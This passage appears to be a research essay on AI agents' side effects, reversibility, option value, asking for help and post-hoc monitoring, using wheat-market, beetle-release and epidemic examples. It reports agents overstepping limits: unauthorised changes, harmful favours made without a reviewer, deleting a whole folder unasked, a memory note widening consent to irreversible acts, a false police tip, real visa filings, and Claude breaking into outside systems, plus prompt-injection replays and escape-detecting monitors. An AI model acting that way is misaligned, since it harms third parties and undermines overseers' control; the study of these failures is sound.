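Here ℓ is the violation the system has just observed, α is the rate of violations the developer will accept, and η sets the size of the adjustment. With η at 0.1 and α at 10%, a violation raises the weight by 0.09 and a clean move lowers it by 0.01. The weight therefore holds steady when one move in ten is a violation.

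Without a penalty, the agent had a violation rate of 21.5% and an average score of 54.0. With a penalty and a 10% target, the violation rate fell by about half, to 10.9%, and the average score fell to 49.0. The penalised agent still scored well above one that always took the safest move, which committed no violations but scored 35.0. These results come from ten runs of one game, in which the overseers could judge each move immediately.

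Remote effects are much harder to handle, because the weight can adjust only after someone observes the harm. Overman and Bayati prove that a delay of D decisions adds at most D/(t + 1) to the average rate of violations after t decisions. Suppose a trading agent places 100 orders a day and harm appears eight months later, so D is about 24,000. The agent would have to place about 2.4 million orders, which would take 66 years, before the bound guarantees that the delay adds less than one percentage point to the violation rate. This calculation also assumes that someone can trace each bankruptcy to an order. Overman and Bayati say the method is not well suited to extremely rare catastrophes.

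An outside forecaster can learn faster if it can try each option from the same starting point. *Agents' Last Doubt* (2026) appears to offer a way to do this. It describes a separate controller that guides a language-model agent without changing the agent itself. The researchers save the state of the agent's software environment and try different kinds of next step from it, such as asking the user, searching for information or making a permanent change. They then train the controller on the results.

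An impact penalty needs to compare two worlds that differ in a single act. This is possible in software, where a program can restore a saved environment exactly. Nobody can save and restore the wheat market, so a forecaster would have to use a model of it. That model might understate the effects of a small act, just as most of the AI weather models that Selz and Craig tested understated the effects of small changes.

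### Side effects in tests of language-model agents

Recent tests of language-model agents mostly cover immediate side effects. *VeriHarm-Bench* (2026) uses the term "harmful success" for cases where a coding agent completes a harmless task but does damage along the way, such as deleting unrelated files. The user sees that the task is done and may not notice the damage.

In *The Helpful Agent Problem*, Choudhury, Sarker and Zilberstein (2026) studied agents that harmed outsiders by helping one another. The agents worked on separate tasks in a shared software project. Each could edit its own files and was supposed to send other changes to a reviewer. When the reviewer was unavailable, agents often made changes for one another, and some of these favours broke software that an absent team relied on. An explicit penalty for side effects reduced the rate of harmful favours from 43.9% to 24.1% and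 the rate of helping from 77.5% to 70.5%, so the agents became somewhat more cautious but still usually helped. Their problem was easier than the wheat agent's, because every change could be made safely and the damage followed directly from an edit.

*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) measures collateral damage without forecasting. It compares what an agent did with a list of the changes the user had authorised, and counts anything extra as damage. Across 11 models and 201 office tasks, agents made unauthorised changes in 15.2% of all runs and in 12.8% of those that achieved the user's goal. The rate was highest, at 38.8%, when the request was ambiguous and the agent should have asked a question first, such as a request to forward an email when two emails have the same subject.

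A list of permitted changes works as well in a chaotic world as in a predictable one, because checking it does not require predicting what happens next. For the same reason, it cannot detect remote harm. The pension fund had authorised the wheat sale and the agricultural agency had authorised the release, so by this measure neither agent caused any collateral damage.

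## Reversible actions and their limits

An impact penalty requires a forecast of what an act will change. Developers can avoid the forecast by letting an agent act freely wherever somebody can reverse the result and requiring human approval everywhere else. But an act that looks reversible can have effects that last. The wheat sale looks safe by this standard because the pension fund could have bought its wheat back the next morning, but the purchase would not have cancelled what other traders did overnight, and the importer might still have failed in October.

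### Restoring, compensating and stopping

"Undoing" an act can mean three different things:

- **Restoration** puts a state back exactly as it was, as when an agent reloads the saved copy of a file.
- **Compensation** accepts that the change happened and makes up for it, for example with a refund or a corrected email.
- **Stopping** prevents further change. An agricultural agency can call off its remaining beetle releases, though the beetles already in the valleys will go on breeding.

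Database engineers have used compensation since the 1980s. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) explains their standard method, the saga, which splits a long job into small transactions and gives each one an operation that undoes its side effects. An agent booking a trip would pair each reservation with a cancellation, so if the flight booking failed, it would cancel the hotel. Some actions can't be undone this way. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) gives the example of a sent email, and warns that when several agents work at once, reversing one agent's actions may require coordination with the others. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, found a way to roll back changes in only 27 of the 435 works it examined.

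### What happens before the reversal

*Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) calls an action *a* reversible if there is an inverse action, *a*⁻¹, that returns the world exactly to its state before *a*, provided nothing else happens in between. If somebody else does *b* after *a* and before *a*⁻¹, the world ends up as if only *b* had happened, provided that *a* and *b* have the same result in either order and the other person would have done *b* even without *a*.

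*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) tested a case where the first condition can fail. An agent edited a text file, and then a second writer did too. Reloading the copy saved before the agent's edit restored the original text but erased the second writer's work. A merge that removed only the agent's edit preserved the later work if it was in a separate paragraph. If the agent and the second writer had changed the same line, the merge left the file unchanged for a human to resolve. In a database, deleting a table the agent had created also deleted a row that somebody had since added. The database then looked exactly as it had before the agent acted, so a check for exact restoration would have missed the loss.

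Market trades usually fail the second condition. The miller would have bought at once if the agent had kept its wheat, but waited a day because the price had dipped. By the time the agent buys the wheat back, the shipowner has given the miller's slot to another customer. Similarly, deleting a message doesn't undo its effects if someone has read it and changed their plans.

In a chaotic system, the leftover difference grows. If differences double every two days, a repurchase that removes 99.9% of the difference the sale made delays the divergence by only about 20 days. By October, the world is as far from its original path as if the agent had never bought anything back. Once effects have spread, the only remedies left are compensation and stopping.

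Stopping or undoing an action can still restore the earlier probabilities of harm. If the sale raised an importer's chance of failure from 1.0% to 1.2% by keeping the price low, buying the wheat back early might return the chance to 1.0%, although different importers would fail than if the sale had never happened. If the agency trapped every beetle, the risk of beetles crowding out the hoverfly would return to zero. For an agent in a chaotic system, "reversible" is more useful if it means that these probabilities can be restored, because no act can restore the old course of events.

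### Recovery classes for agent tools

Waghmare and Sufi have tried to make developers state what they assume about recovery. They sorted 536 agent tools, such as commands for editing files or sending messages, into five classes. The tools come from 20 servers that use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting AI models to other software.

| Class | What recovery requires | Tools | Suggested policy |
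|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing | 333 | Act |
| R1, restorable | Writing back a recorded state | 31 | Act, then notify |
| R2, compensable | A further action at a bounded, knowable cost | 18 | Ask, or use an approved budget |
| R3, hard to recover | A human, an outside process or unlimited effort | 39 | Ask each time |
| R4, irreversible | Nothing would work | 115 | Act only with explicit authorisation |

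A tool qualifies as restorable only if there is a full record of the earlier state, whoever is acting can already write that state back without another person's help, and no outsider has seen, received or acted on the changed state. The pension fund agent's sale fails the last condition once anyone has traded with the agent.

The sale might still count as compensable if the fund could put a limit on the cost of buying the wheat back. But for class R2, the acting party is the one who must accept any remaining difference, and a purchase that satisfies the pension fund does not help the miller. The classes are therefore a better guide to what a deployer can recover than to what third parties can.

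It is also unclear how reliably people can apply the classes. Sufi reviewed a sample of 150 tools and gave ratings for 148. An AI had proposed 139 of these ratings, and Sufi approved them in batches. Only 75 of the 148 ratings matched the original class, while 67 were higher and six were lower. The sample included all 31 tools originally classed as restorable, but the review put only two tools in that class. Some of the disagreement was about whether to assume an outsider might have observed the change. The exercise cannot show which set of ratings is right, because there was only one reviewer, who was also an author and saw the AI's suggestions. It suggests, however, that exact restoration is hard to guarantee even for ordinary software.

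Waghmare and Sufi then applied their rules to 2,158 recorded runs of an older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In 29 of these runs, an attacker succeeded by planting instructions in the material the agent read, and the researchers could identify the action responsible. A simple rule requiring approval before any change would have paused that action in 18 of the 29 runs, while the new rules would have paused it in all of them. The new rules also treat a call that could send data out as irreversible once the agent has read any data, unless the call's destination is on an approved list. In 1,209 ordinary runs, the new rules would have required approval 1,904 times and the simple rule 1,895 times, just under 1.6 times per run for both.

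The score included the 11 additional attacks only because Waghmare and Sufi treated a visit to a web page as a possible leak, since an agent can send private data to a site when requesting a page. When they counted such visits as ordinary reading, the score fell back to 18. The replay is good evidence that a tool which appears only to read can have irreversible effects. It provides little evidence about the rest of the classification, and because nobody reran the agents, it doesn't show what the agents or their users would have done after a pause.

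Agents use harmless tools far more often than dangerous ones. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined almost a million tool calls and found that only 0.8% appeared irreversible, although 21% of the tools in Waghmare and Sufi's registry are in the irreversible class. A human appeared to be involved in 73% of the calls. Claude judged each call separately, so the 0.8% is a poor measure of remote effects. For example, a trade can look reversible on its own because the agent could make the opposite trade.

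### Checking before acting and revising afterwards

Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *POLAR*, built a program that looks for a way back before an agent acts. For each tool, a person first writes down which other tools could reverse it and how completely. When the agent proposes a change, the program searches these notes for a sequence of steps that would reverse it, and scores each step:

- An exact inverse scores w, the note-writer's confidence in it, which is at most 1.
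- An inverse that works only under some condition, such as within a time limit, scores w if the condition holds and 0 otherwise.
- A compensating step scores w × (1 − loss), where the loss is the share that it fails to recover.
- An action that uses something up for good, or has effects outside the system, scores 0.

The sequence gets the score of its lowest-scoring step, and the program blocks the action if that score is below 0.80. With a confidence of 0.95, a step that loses 10% scores 0.855 and passes, while one that loses 20% scores 0.76 and fails.

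Kang and colleagues tried this with six models on simulated customer-service jobs for an airline, a shop and a telecoms company. The average task score rose in eight of the 18 combinations of model and business. Four of the six models improved on the airline jobs, by 0.11 to 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1, but five of the six did worse on the shop jobs. There the program often blocked returns because they had effects outside the system, even though customers are usually entitled to make them.

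The airline gains may not have come from the search for inverses. Kang and colleagues also tested a version that recognised only exact inverses. The airline's tools had none, so this version blocked almost every change, yet it still raised one model's score by 0.087, compared with 0.080 for the full version. Blocking almost every change worked as well as checking reversibility, at least for a weak model that often made mistakes. The scores don't measure how much harm the program prevented.

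Zhai and colleagues address the case where a user changes their mind while the agent is working. They sort actions into those that change nothing, those with an exact inverse, those the agent can only compensate for, and those that are irreversible. Their method finds the earliest compensable or irreversible action that conflicts with the new instruction, reverses or compensates for everything from that point on, and makes a new plan. They prove that restarting there takes the least effort, provided that going back further never takes less.

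In 1,008 runs with the model DeepSeek-V3, an automated judge scored this partial method 3.07 out of 5 for quality and starting again from scratch 3.17, a difference small enough to be chance. Starting again wasted an average of 11.4 completed steps per run, compared with 0.78 for the partial method. The tools were simulated, and each came with a correct label for how far the agent could reverse its effects.

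The main theoretical result is that a better planner cannot remove the downsides of compensation or undo an irreversible act. A developer can reduce these downsides only by changing the tools or leaving the irreversible steps until last. One reason to leave them until last, given in *Designing for Doubt* (2026), is that an early irreversible step limits every later correction, so its downsides include everything that follows from it.

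The program by Kang and colleagues and the method by Zhai and colleagues both treat the agent's surroundings as a set of records that change when the agent changes them. This works for an airline's bookings, but neither can represent a miller who reacts to a price, and their guarantees do not cover such reactions.

### The value of waiting

People who cannot reverse an act can sometimes postpone it until they know more. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, showed that being able to wait has a value of its own, and Claude Henry published a similar result the same year. Economists call this value option value or, more precisely, quasi-option value.

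Suppose the agricultural agency is considering a new insect. There is a 70% chance that the insect is benign and will be worth 10 in each of the next two periods. Otherwise it is harmful and will cause a loss of 15 in each of those periods.

| Choice | Calculation | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Release now, with no way to stop | 0.7 × 20 − 0.3 × 30 | 5 |
| Wait one period, learn which it is, then decide | 0.7 × 10 | 7 |
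| Wait one period, learn nothing, then release | 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 15 | 2.5 |
| Release now, and stop after one period if it is harmful | 0.7 × 20 − 0.3 × 15 | 9.5 |

*Quasi-Option Value* (Fisher and Hanemann, 1985) calculates option value as the value of waiting with learning minus the value of waiting without it, which here is 7 − 2.5 = 4.5. An agency that ignored the chance to learn would compare 5 with 2.5 and release the insect immediately, while one that considered it would compare 5 with 7 and wait. The 7 already includes the option value, so adding 4.5 to it would count that value twice.

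By this reasoning, an irreversible act can still be the right choice. If the chance that the insect is benign were 80%, releasing it irreversibly now would be worth 10, and waiting would be worth 8 even with perfect learning. Arrow and Fisher said that irreversibility only reduces an act's benefits, and that the act may still be worth doing.

The learning also has to be fairly reliable. Let r be the probability that a one-period study gives the right answer, whether the insect is benign or harmful. If the agency releases the insect only after a favourable result, waiting is worth

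0.7 × r × 10 − 0.3 × (1 − r) × 15 = 11.5r − 4.5

This exceeds 5 only if r is above about 0.83, so a study that is right three times out of four would not justify the delay.

Chaos can prevent the necessary learning. A year of fieldwork might show whether the beetles compete with hoverflies, and that finding would still hold the next year, but it could not show whether the winds eight months after a later release will carry the beetles to the orchards. If all the uncertainty were about the winds, the agency would learn nothing in a year, and waiting would be worth 2.5. The OECD likewise states in its guidance on cost-benefit analysis that uncertainty and irreversibility create option value only when there is also an opportunity to learn.

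A release that the agency can stop has the highest value in the table, but only if someone notices the harm in time and the attempt to stop it works. If stopping fails with probability f, the value falls to 9.5 − 4.5f, which is still better than waiting and learning as long as stopping works more than about 44% of the time. A release on an island might meet that threshold. In the original case, the beetles turned up in a distant district where nobody was looking for them, and by then it may have been too late to remove them.

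Sometimes an agent can get information only by acting, as in Fisher and Hanemann's example of drilling an exploratory oil well. They agree that such cases strengthen the argument for taking some action. They think environmental dangers are usually different, because biologists can study a species without anyone developing the land where it lives. The wheat agent can make a small sale to learn its immediate effect on prices, but it can't learn which importer a later sale would ruin, either by selling or by waiting.

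### Agents that ask when they are unsure

An agent can also leave an uncertain decision to a human. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, describe an idealised agent that does this:

1. The agent considers many models of how the world might work and gives each a probability, which it updates as it learns.
2. It takes the most probable models until together they account for more than a fixed share β of the total, such as 95%.
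3. It judges each plan by the worst expected reward that any of these models predicts, and prefers the plan whose worst case is best.
4. It hands the decision to a human mentor if the mentor seems likely to do considerably better, or if every plan has a worst case of zero.

The method can guard against harms that the designers never thought of. For any event that has not yet happened, there is a possible model that matches the real world until the event occurs and then predicts zero reward forever. Past experience can't distinguish this model from the truth. If β is high enough, the agent keeps the model under consideration, and any plan that would cause the event has a worst case of zero. Cohen and Hutter prove that the probability of the agent ever causing the event for the first time on its own is at most

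(1 − β)/w

where w is the probability the agent originally gave to that model. If w is 0.001, a β of 99.999% keeps the risk below 1%. A β of 95% gives a bound of 50, which guarantees nothing, since no probability exceeds 1.

Nobody could run this agent in a complicated world, because the calculations are too large. Chaos is also a problem, because the proof covers only events that a model can recognise from the agent's history and current action. Whether today's sale will bankrupt a particular importer depends on market details the agent has never observed, so the guarantee does not seem to cover it. A broader event, such as the first release of a new species, is easy to recognise, so the agent would hand that decision to its mentor.

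But the mentor may do the same thing, as a careful expert would have done in all three original cases. Deferring to a human protects people from an agent's bad judgment, and from its ignorance when the human knows more, but neither caused these harms.

Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, have a stronger result about how often an agent needs to ask. Their agent asks when its situation is unlike any in which it has already had advice. Over time its performance approaches the mentor's, and the share of decisions on which it asks falls towards zero. The fall can be slow. If n numbers describe a situation and the agent makes T decisions, the bound on its questions grows in proportion to

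T^((2n+1)/(2n+2))

Ignoring constant factors, 10,000 decisions would require about 1,000 questions if one number described each situation, and about 6,600 if ten did.

The result assumes that advice which is safe in one situation is probably safe in a similar one, and the team cites a proof that avoiding catastrophe is impossible without some such assumption. The assumption may hold even in a chaotic market, because it concerns the probability of catastrophe, and probabilities usually change much less abruptly than outcomes do. Two almost identical mornings in March can lead to completely different conditions by October, but similar sales on those mornings may carry nearly the same risk, even if they ruin different importers.

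Today's agents check with users less consistently than these theories require. Anthropic found that its coding agent, Claude Code, stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. But *AgentAbstain* (2026) describes a test in which the instruction given to Gemini 3 Flash was expanded from archiving one file to deleting everything in a folder, and the model deleted everything without asking. In another test, only a lack of funds prevented a $5 million transfer.

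An agent can also learn to stop asking for confirmation. In *The Memory Trap* (2026), a user asked an agent to delete a file the user had added that morning and told it not to check first. The agent saved a note for future sessions saying that this user preferred action to confirmation "even for irreversible actions", though the user had said nothing about irreversible actions. A developer who relies on deferral therefore has to check what the agent remembers as well as how it behaves before it has any memories.

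### The precautionary principle and the cost of inaction

The precautionary principle applies similar reasoning to public policy. In the version governments adopted in the 1992 Rio Declaration, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. Stronger versions forbid an activity until whoever wants to carry it out has shown that it is safe. A strong version would keep the beetles in their cages until the agency had ruled out serious damage to other insects.

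This has some appeal for AI agents. The developer and deployer usually know more about an agent than its potential victims do, so it seems fair to ask them for the evidence. Also, if the agency keeps the beetles caged now, it can still release them next year, but it may not be able to recall them once they are out.

The main objection is that inaction can be irreversible too. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has argued that strong versions of the precautionary principle forbid every option, because regulation and inaction both carry risks. In the school closure example, if the ministry's agent closes the schools, some pupils may never catch up on the lessons they miss, but if it leaves them open, some people may die of infections that a closure would have prevented. A rule against any choice that might do irreversible harm would forbid both options, and a rule that favoured doing nothing would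 take no account of the deaths.

Option value handles this case better, because it doesn't assume that waiting keeps more options open. Suppose the coming wave may be severe or mild, and the ministry will know which in a week. Each week of closure costs 4 units of lost schooling. In a severe wave, closing now for three weeks saves 40 units of health, a net gain of 28. Closing a week late, for two weeks, saves only 15, a net gain of 7. In a mild wave closing saves nothing, and the ministry would reopen after a week, having lost 4. If p is the chance of a severe wave, then

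closing now = 28p − 4(1 − p) = 32p − 4

waiting a week = 7p

Closing now is better if p is above 0.16. Waiting gives up more than closing does, because infections multiply during the week and the ministry can't undo them. It can reopen schools, although it can't restore the lost lessons. If each week of closure caused a loss of 12 units instead of 4, closing now would be better only if p were above 0.75. The right choice depends on these figures rather than on which option counts as "doing nothing".

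Chaos makes the objection more general, because either choice leads to outbreaks months later that the other would have avoided. If "irreversible" meant only that the world would never be the same, a ban on irreversible acts would forbid everything, including waiting. The word is useful for decisions only when it refers to lasting changes in the odds or in what people can still do, which relative reachability is also meant to measure. A breeding population of beetles is such a change, but a single wheat sale that only affects which importers fail is not.

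An agent that asks for approval also needs instructions for when nobody answers. Not acting is a sensible default in the beetle case, because the beetles can stay in their cages for another month. In a fast-growing epidemic, a ministry might instead authorise its agent to close schools for one week, after which they would reopen automatically unless an official extended the closure.

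## Watching and correcting after the agent has acted

If a school closure lapses after a week, the ministry must look at the latest infections before extending it. Nobody has to forecast the whole epidemic, because each decision only has to last until the next one. The ministry's duty is to notice what happens and respond, which it may be able to do even when it could not have predicted the outcome. This works only if the effects appear while there is still time to respond.

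### How often to review

The method is a loop:

1. Forecast only as far as the predictability horizon.
2. Take a small step.
3. Observe what happens.
4. Revise the plan before the horizon arrives, and forecast again.

The horizon formula also gives the time between reviews. Suppose a step leaves the system off target by δ₀, the gap grows at rate λ, and the deployer can correct a gap no larger than C. If the review comes after time R and the response takes a further time L, the gap has by then grown to δ₀ e^(λ(R + L)). The correction is large enough only if

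R ≤ (1/λ) ln(C/δ₀) − L

If the gap doubles every two days and the deployer can correct a gap up to ten times its original size, it stays correctable for about 6.6 days. If responding takes two days, the deployer has to review at least every 4.6 days, even though a forecast in the earlier weather example stayed useful for 13 days. If responding takes a week, no review schedule is frequent enough, and the deployer has to respond faster, take smaller steps or not act.

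The target here is something like a range of prices or a number of infections. It can't be the course events would have taken without the agent, because nobody can observe that.

### Effects that appear after the review

Suppose the agricultural agency releases beetles every week and inspects the valleys every month. The inspections show fewer aphids and no problems. By the time the orchards fail, after about 35 weeks, the agency has made 35 releases. The number of acts whose effects have not yet appeared is the rate of acting multiplied by the delay, so an agency that will accept only five releases with effects still to appear can make one every seven weeks.

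An earlier warning sign would shorten the delay, but more frequent inspections of the valleys would not. If traps around the valleys caught stray beetles within eight weeks, the same limit would allow a release every 11 days. In the wheat sale, there is no such early sign of which importer will fail.

A review can also come too late to undo a simple mistake. In an example from an OpenAI white paper, *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems* by Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues, a user asks an agent to buy supplies for a Japanese cheesecake. The agent instead buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan, and the user notices too late to get a refund.

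### Vaccines and surveillance

Regulators keep watching medicines after approving them because trials can miss rare harms. If a vaccine injures one infant in 10,000, a trial that vaccinates 10,000 infants has a 37% chance of seeing no injuries.

American regulators licensed RotaShield, a vaccine against rotavirus, which causes diarrhoea, in August 1998. Its trials had found five cases of a dangerous bowel blockage among about 10,000 vaccinated infants, too few to distinguish from chance. By July 1999, after about 1.5 million doses, the national surveillance system had received 15 reports of the blockage. That month, health officials recommended suspending the vaccine, and the manufacturer withdrew it in October. Later estimates put the risk at about one in 10,000.

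Surveillance worked because officials knew what to look for and most of the blockages came within two weeks of a dose. It failed for DES, the pregnancy drug behind the *Sindell* case. The cancers appeared in the daughters of women who had taken it, often when the daughters were in their teens or twenties, and doctors made the connection only in 1971, after prescribing the drug for some thirty years.

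Withdrawing a product can also do harm. Rotavirus was killing roughly half a million children a year, mostly in poor countries, and no replacement for RotaShield was widely available until 2006.

### Ducks and cod

Wildlife managers call the loop adaptive management. Since 1995 the US Fish and Wildlife Service has used competing models of the mallard population to set duck-hunting rules. The models disagree about whether hunting adds to natural deaths or partly replaces them, and about how much crowding reduces breeding. Each model predicts the next spring's population, survey crews count the ducks from the air, and the Service adjusts each model's weight:

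new weight ∝ old weight × probability the model gave to the observed count

If two models start with equal weights, and the observed count had a probability of 0.3 under one and 0.1 under the other, their weights become 0.75 and 0.25. Nobody has to forecast next year's rain, because the count already reflects the rain's effect on the ducks. But the Service gets only one count a year, and it has chosen the most permissive hunting rules for most of the period, so it has learned little about what stricter rules would do.

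The method also depends on measuring the right thing. In the 1980s, Canadian scientists estimated the size of the northern cod stock off Newfoundland partly from trawlers' catch rates. Catch rates stayed high while the stock shrank, because the remaining fish gathered in dense shoals that crews could still find. The government closed the fishery in 1992, after the stock had collapsed, and did not declare the closure over until 2024.

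In 2007, Carl Walters, one of the inventors of adaptive management, reviewed about 100 attempts at it and judged most of them failures because the managers never carried out the planned experiments. Agencies would not pay for the monitoring, officials did not want to admit uncertainty, and nobody took the lead. A promise to watch an AI agent's effects could fail in the same way unless the deployer sets a budget for the monitoring and puts someone in charge of it before the agent acts.

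### Trading halts that speed up selling

Stock exchanges intervene much faster. American exchanges stop all share trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls 7% below the previous day's close, and do so again at 13%. At 20% they close for the day. The 7% rule stopped trading on four days in March 2020. A pause can help, as a five-second pause did in the 2010 flash crash, but traders who expect one may rush to sell before it starts.

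Suppose a trader plans to sell this afternoon. Selling now would lose 1 unit on the price, while being stuck with the shares during a halt would lose 3. Selling now is better if the chance of a halt is above one third. As prices fall, that chance rises above one third for more traders, and their sales push prices closer to the threshold for a halt.

*The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) found this "magnet effect" in a model of investors' behaviour. Prices became much more volatile as the market approached the threshold, which made a halt more likely, and trading increased sharply. Market data supported these predictions. According to MIT Sloan, simply having a halt rule also generally lowered prices in the model, and Chen asked whether such frequent pauses were necessary during a major economic shock.

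China had a worse experience with circuit breakers. In January 2016 its exchanges introduced rules that halted trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and closed the market for the day after a 7% fall. The market reached both thresholds on 4 January, the first trading day under the rules, and again on 7 January, after which regulators suspended them. *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* concludes that the halts failed to stabilise the market and slowed the adjustment of prices to new information. When trading resumed after the first halt, a further fall of two percentage points would close the market, so anyone who wanted to sell had good reason to do so quickly.

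The magnet effect can also pull prices upwards. *The magnet effect of circuit breakers and its interactions with price limits* (2020) looked at a few shares that rose to their daily price ceilings while the rest of the market collapsed. By one measure, the pull towards the ceiling was six times as strong when the index came within 3% of a market-wide halt. These cases are weaker evidence about selling than the Chinese halts, but they suggest that one safeguard can interfere with another.

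Better-designed circuit breakers may reduce the magnet effect, in which traders rush to trade before a halt. In the model from *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers*, the effect was weaker when the halt was triggered by volatility than when it was triggered by a price level. Switching off a whole group of AI agents at a known threshold would probably cause a similar rush, since each agent would have a reason to finish its trades first.

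### Kill switches

A kill switch stops one trader and leaves the rest of the market open. A 2017 EU regulation requires firms that trade by algorithm to be able to cancel all their unexecuted orders immediately and to identify which algorithm and which trader, desk or client is responsible for each order. Their monitoring systems must raise an alert within five seconds of a problem. American rules are less specific. Since 2010 the SEC has required brokers with direct access to exchanges to block orders above preset limits, but it does not explicitly require a kill switch. The CFTC proposed such controls for automated futures trading in 2015 and withdrew the proposal in 2020.

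The broker Knight Capital's losses on 1 August 2012 show why this matters. A faulty software update made one of its servers send a stream of unintended orders, and the firm lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. The SEC found that before the market opened, Knight's systems had sent staff 97 emails mentioning the error. The firm had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally did not review them. While trying to fix the problem, staff made it worse by removing the new software from the seven servers where it was working correctly.

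Knight had a record of the error, but nobody was assigned to read it. A kill switch would have limited Knight's loss, but it would not have helped the grain importer. A kill switch cancels only unfilled orders, and the pension fund's agent had finished selling within hours.

### Steering a chaotic system

Small disturbances grow in a chaotic system, so somebody who can forecast it for a short time may be able to steer it with very little force. Miyoshi and Sun (2022), in *Control simulation experiment with Lorenz's butterfly attractor*, tried this on Lorenz's three-equation model. They treated one run of the model as the real weather and tried to keep it in one of the model's two regimes. Their control program received only noisy measurements, one set every eight steps, and worked as follows:

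1. It combined the new measurements with its previous forecast to estimate the present state.
2. It ran three forecasts from slightly different states.
3. If none of them changed regime, it did nothing until the next measurements.
4. If any did, it nudged the "real" weather at each step until the next measurements. It worked out the nudge from the difference between a forecast that changed regime and one that did not.

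Miyoshi and Sun ran each version 40 times, for 8,000 steps each. The model takes about 75 steps to complete one circuit of a regime. Control rarely worked with forecasts shorter than two and a half circuits, but with forecasts of four circuits, nudging a single variable was enough. The nudges could be as small as 3% of the typical measurement error, but nudges half that size rarely worked. Random nudges did not work.

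Small nudges did no harm when the program raised a false alarm, but unnecessary nudges made control less successful once they were about as large as the system's own movement in one step. Many small nudges failed to prevent the regime change they were aimed at, but control worked much less well without them because their effects added up.

The program kept correcting the system within the predictability horizon rather than extending that horizon. It used about 37 sets of measurements during the time each forecast covered. In *Control simulation experiments of extreme events with the Lorenz-96 model*, Sun, Miyoshi and Richard (2023) then used small, pre-designed nudges to avoid extreme events in another simplified chaotic model, again with incomplete and imperfect observations.

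Both experiments are very different from real weather, and even more different from a wheat market. The program in the 2022 experiment used the same equations as the simulated weather it was steering, and could push that weather in whatever direction it calculated. Nobody has such equations for the decisions of millers and shipowners.

### Whether the power to steer creates a duty

Miyoshi and Sun hope that such methods could one day move extreme rain away from places where it would cause a disaster, but they say any real use would need social, ethical and legal agreement. The rain would still have to fall somewhere. If an agent moved a flood from a city of 100,000 people to a valley of 1,000, far fewer people would suffer, but those in the valley would know whom to blame. They would otherwise have been safe, so the attributable fraction for their losses would be close to 100%.

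English and American courts generally impose no duty to rescue a stranger. They do recognise a duty in some special relationships, and often when the defendant created the danger. A company that merely owns a weather-steering agent would therefore have no legal duty to use it. A public authority responsible for flood protection would have a stronger moral duty, because once a cheap and reliable alternative existed, leaving the flood on its course would be a choice. The authority would need a fair procedure for deciding who bears the risk, and it should compensate people in the valley.

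The case for a duty to steer is much weaker when a nudge changes who suffers without reducing the total harm. If two towns each had an agent trying to push storms towards the other, both might be worse off than if neither steered. Likewise, the pension fund would have no reason to steer the market to save one importer from bankruptcy if another importer failed instead.

### A false police tip

A 2026 incident shows that people can learn of an agent's action late even when its effect is immediate. On 18 July, Anthropic was testing its model Claude Haiku 4.5 by having it make up example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. One page belonged to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders, and the model submitted a form suggesting it might have information about a killing. According to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the police learned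 of this only when Anthropic told them on 7 October, 81 days later. They then found that the website had marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to them.

Anthropic already had a record of what the model did. *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* (Rijo, 2026) describes how the company searched its records. A review that began in July first concentrated on cybersecurity tests. Anthropic then checked other runs with possible internet access for equally serious incidents, and only afterwards searched for milder ones such as the false tip. Looking for the most dangerous cases first was sensible, but if the tip had reached a detective, 81 days would have been more than enough time for the detective to waste effort on a false lead.

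The size of the records partly explains the delay. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes an earlier search for cases in which Claude had broken into outside systems. A scan of about 141,000 transcripts found three cases but missed some relevant transcripts, and the company discovered a fourth incident, from January, only in August. It then searched about 481 million transcripts, first picking out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, which Claude reviewed. This search found the same four incidents and no others as serious. If a reviewer wrongly flagged one in 1,000 harmless transcripts, people would have to check about 9,200 false alarms to find the four real incidents.

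Noticing a mistake late also allows it to recur. Cross (2026), in *Anthropic AI Agent Filed Real Visa Forms on US Gov Site*, reports that Anthropic's agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the State Department in May and August, after practice versions of the site failed to load. If someone had noticed and fixed the cause in May, the agents probably would not have submitted the August forms.

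Anthropic reported these and other cases on 9 October in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). It described their real-world impact as minimal and said it had notified every government agency involved. It also cut off live internet access for its internal evaluations until it could confirm that new monitoring tools worked reliably. One tool, described in Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, detects attempts to escape a test environment and unexpected internet access. It blocks the action before it happens, ends the task and alerts a human. This is far better than finding the action months later, but such a tool would not block an approved beetle release.

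### Logs, identities and reports

For an AI agent, noticing and responding requires at least four things:

- **An action log** that records what the agent did, when, and on what information. The deployer should keep it for longer than the slowest effect it is watching for.
- **An identity** that outsiders can trace to the deployer. If the false tip had carried one, the police could have contacted Anthropic without waiting for Anthropic to find it.
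- **Incident reports** that reach the people affected and other deployers of the same agent.
- **A named party** with the authority and money to respond.

Physical effects are harder to keep identifiable. Entomologists can mark released insects with coloured powder, but the beetles in the orchards eight months later might be their unmarked descendants. The agency would need a genetic marker to trace them.

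Reporting deadlines usually start when a company discovers an incident. California requires developers of the most advanced models to report critical safety incidents within 15 days of discovering them, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The EU's AI Act generally gives providers of high-risk systems up to 15 days after they become aware of a serious incident, and less for deaths. These deadlines do not penalise a company for being slow to look for incidents. The EU deadline also depends on somebody establishing a causal link, or a reasonable likelihood of one, between the system and the harm, which nobody could do for the care home outbreak.

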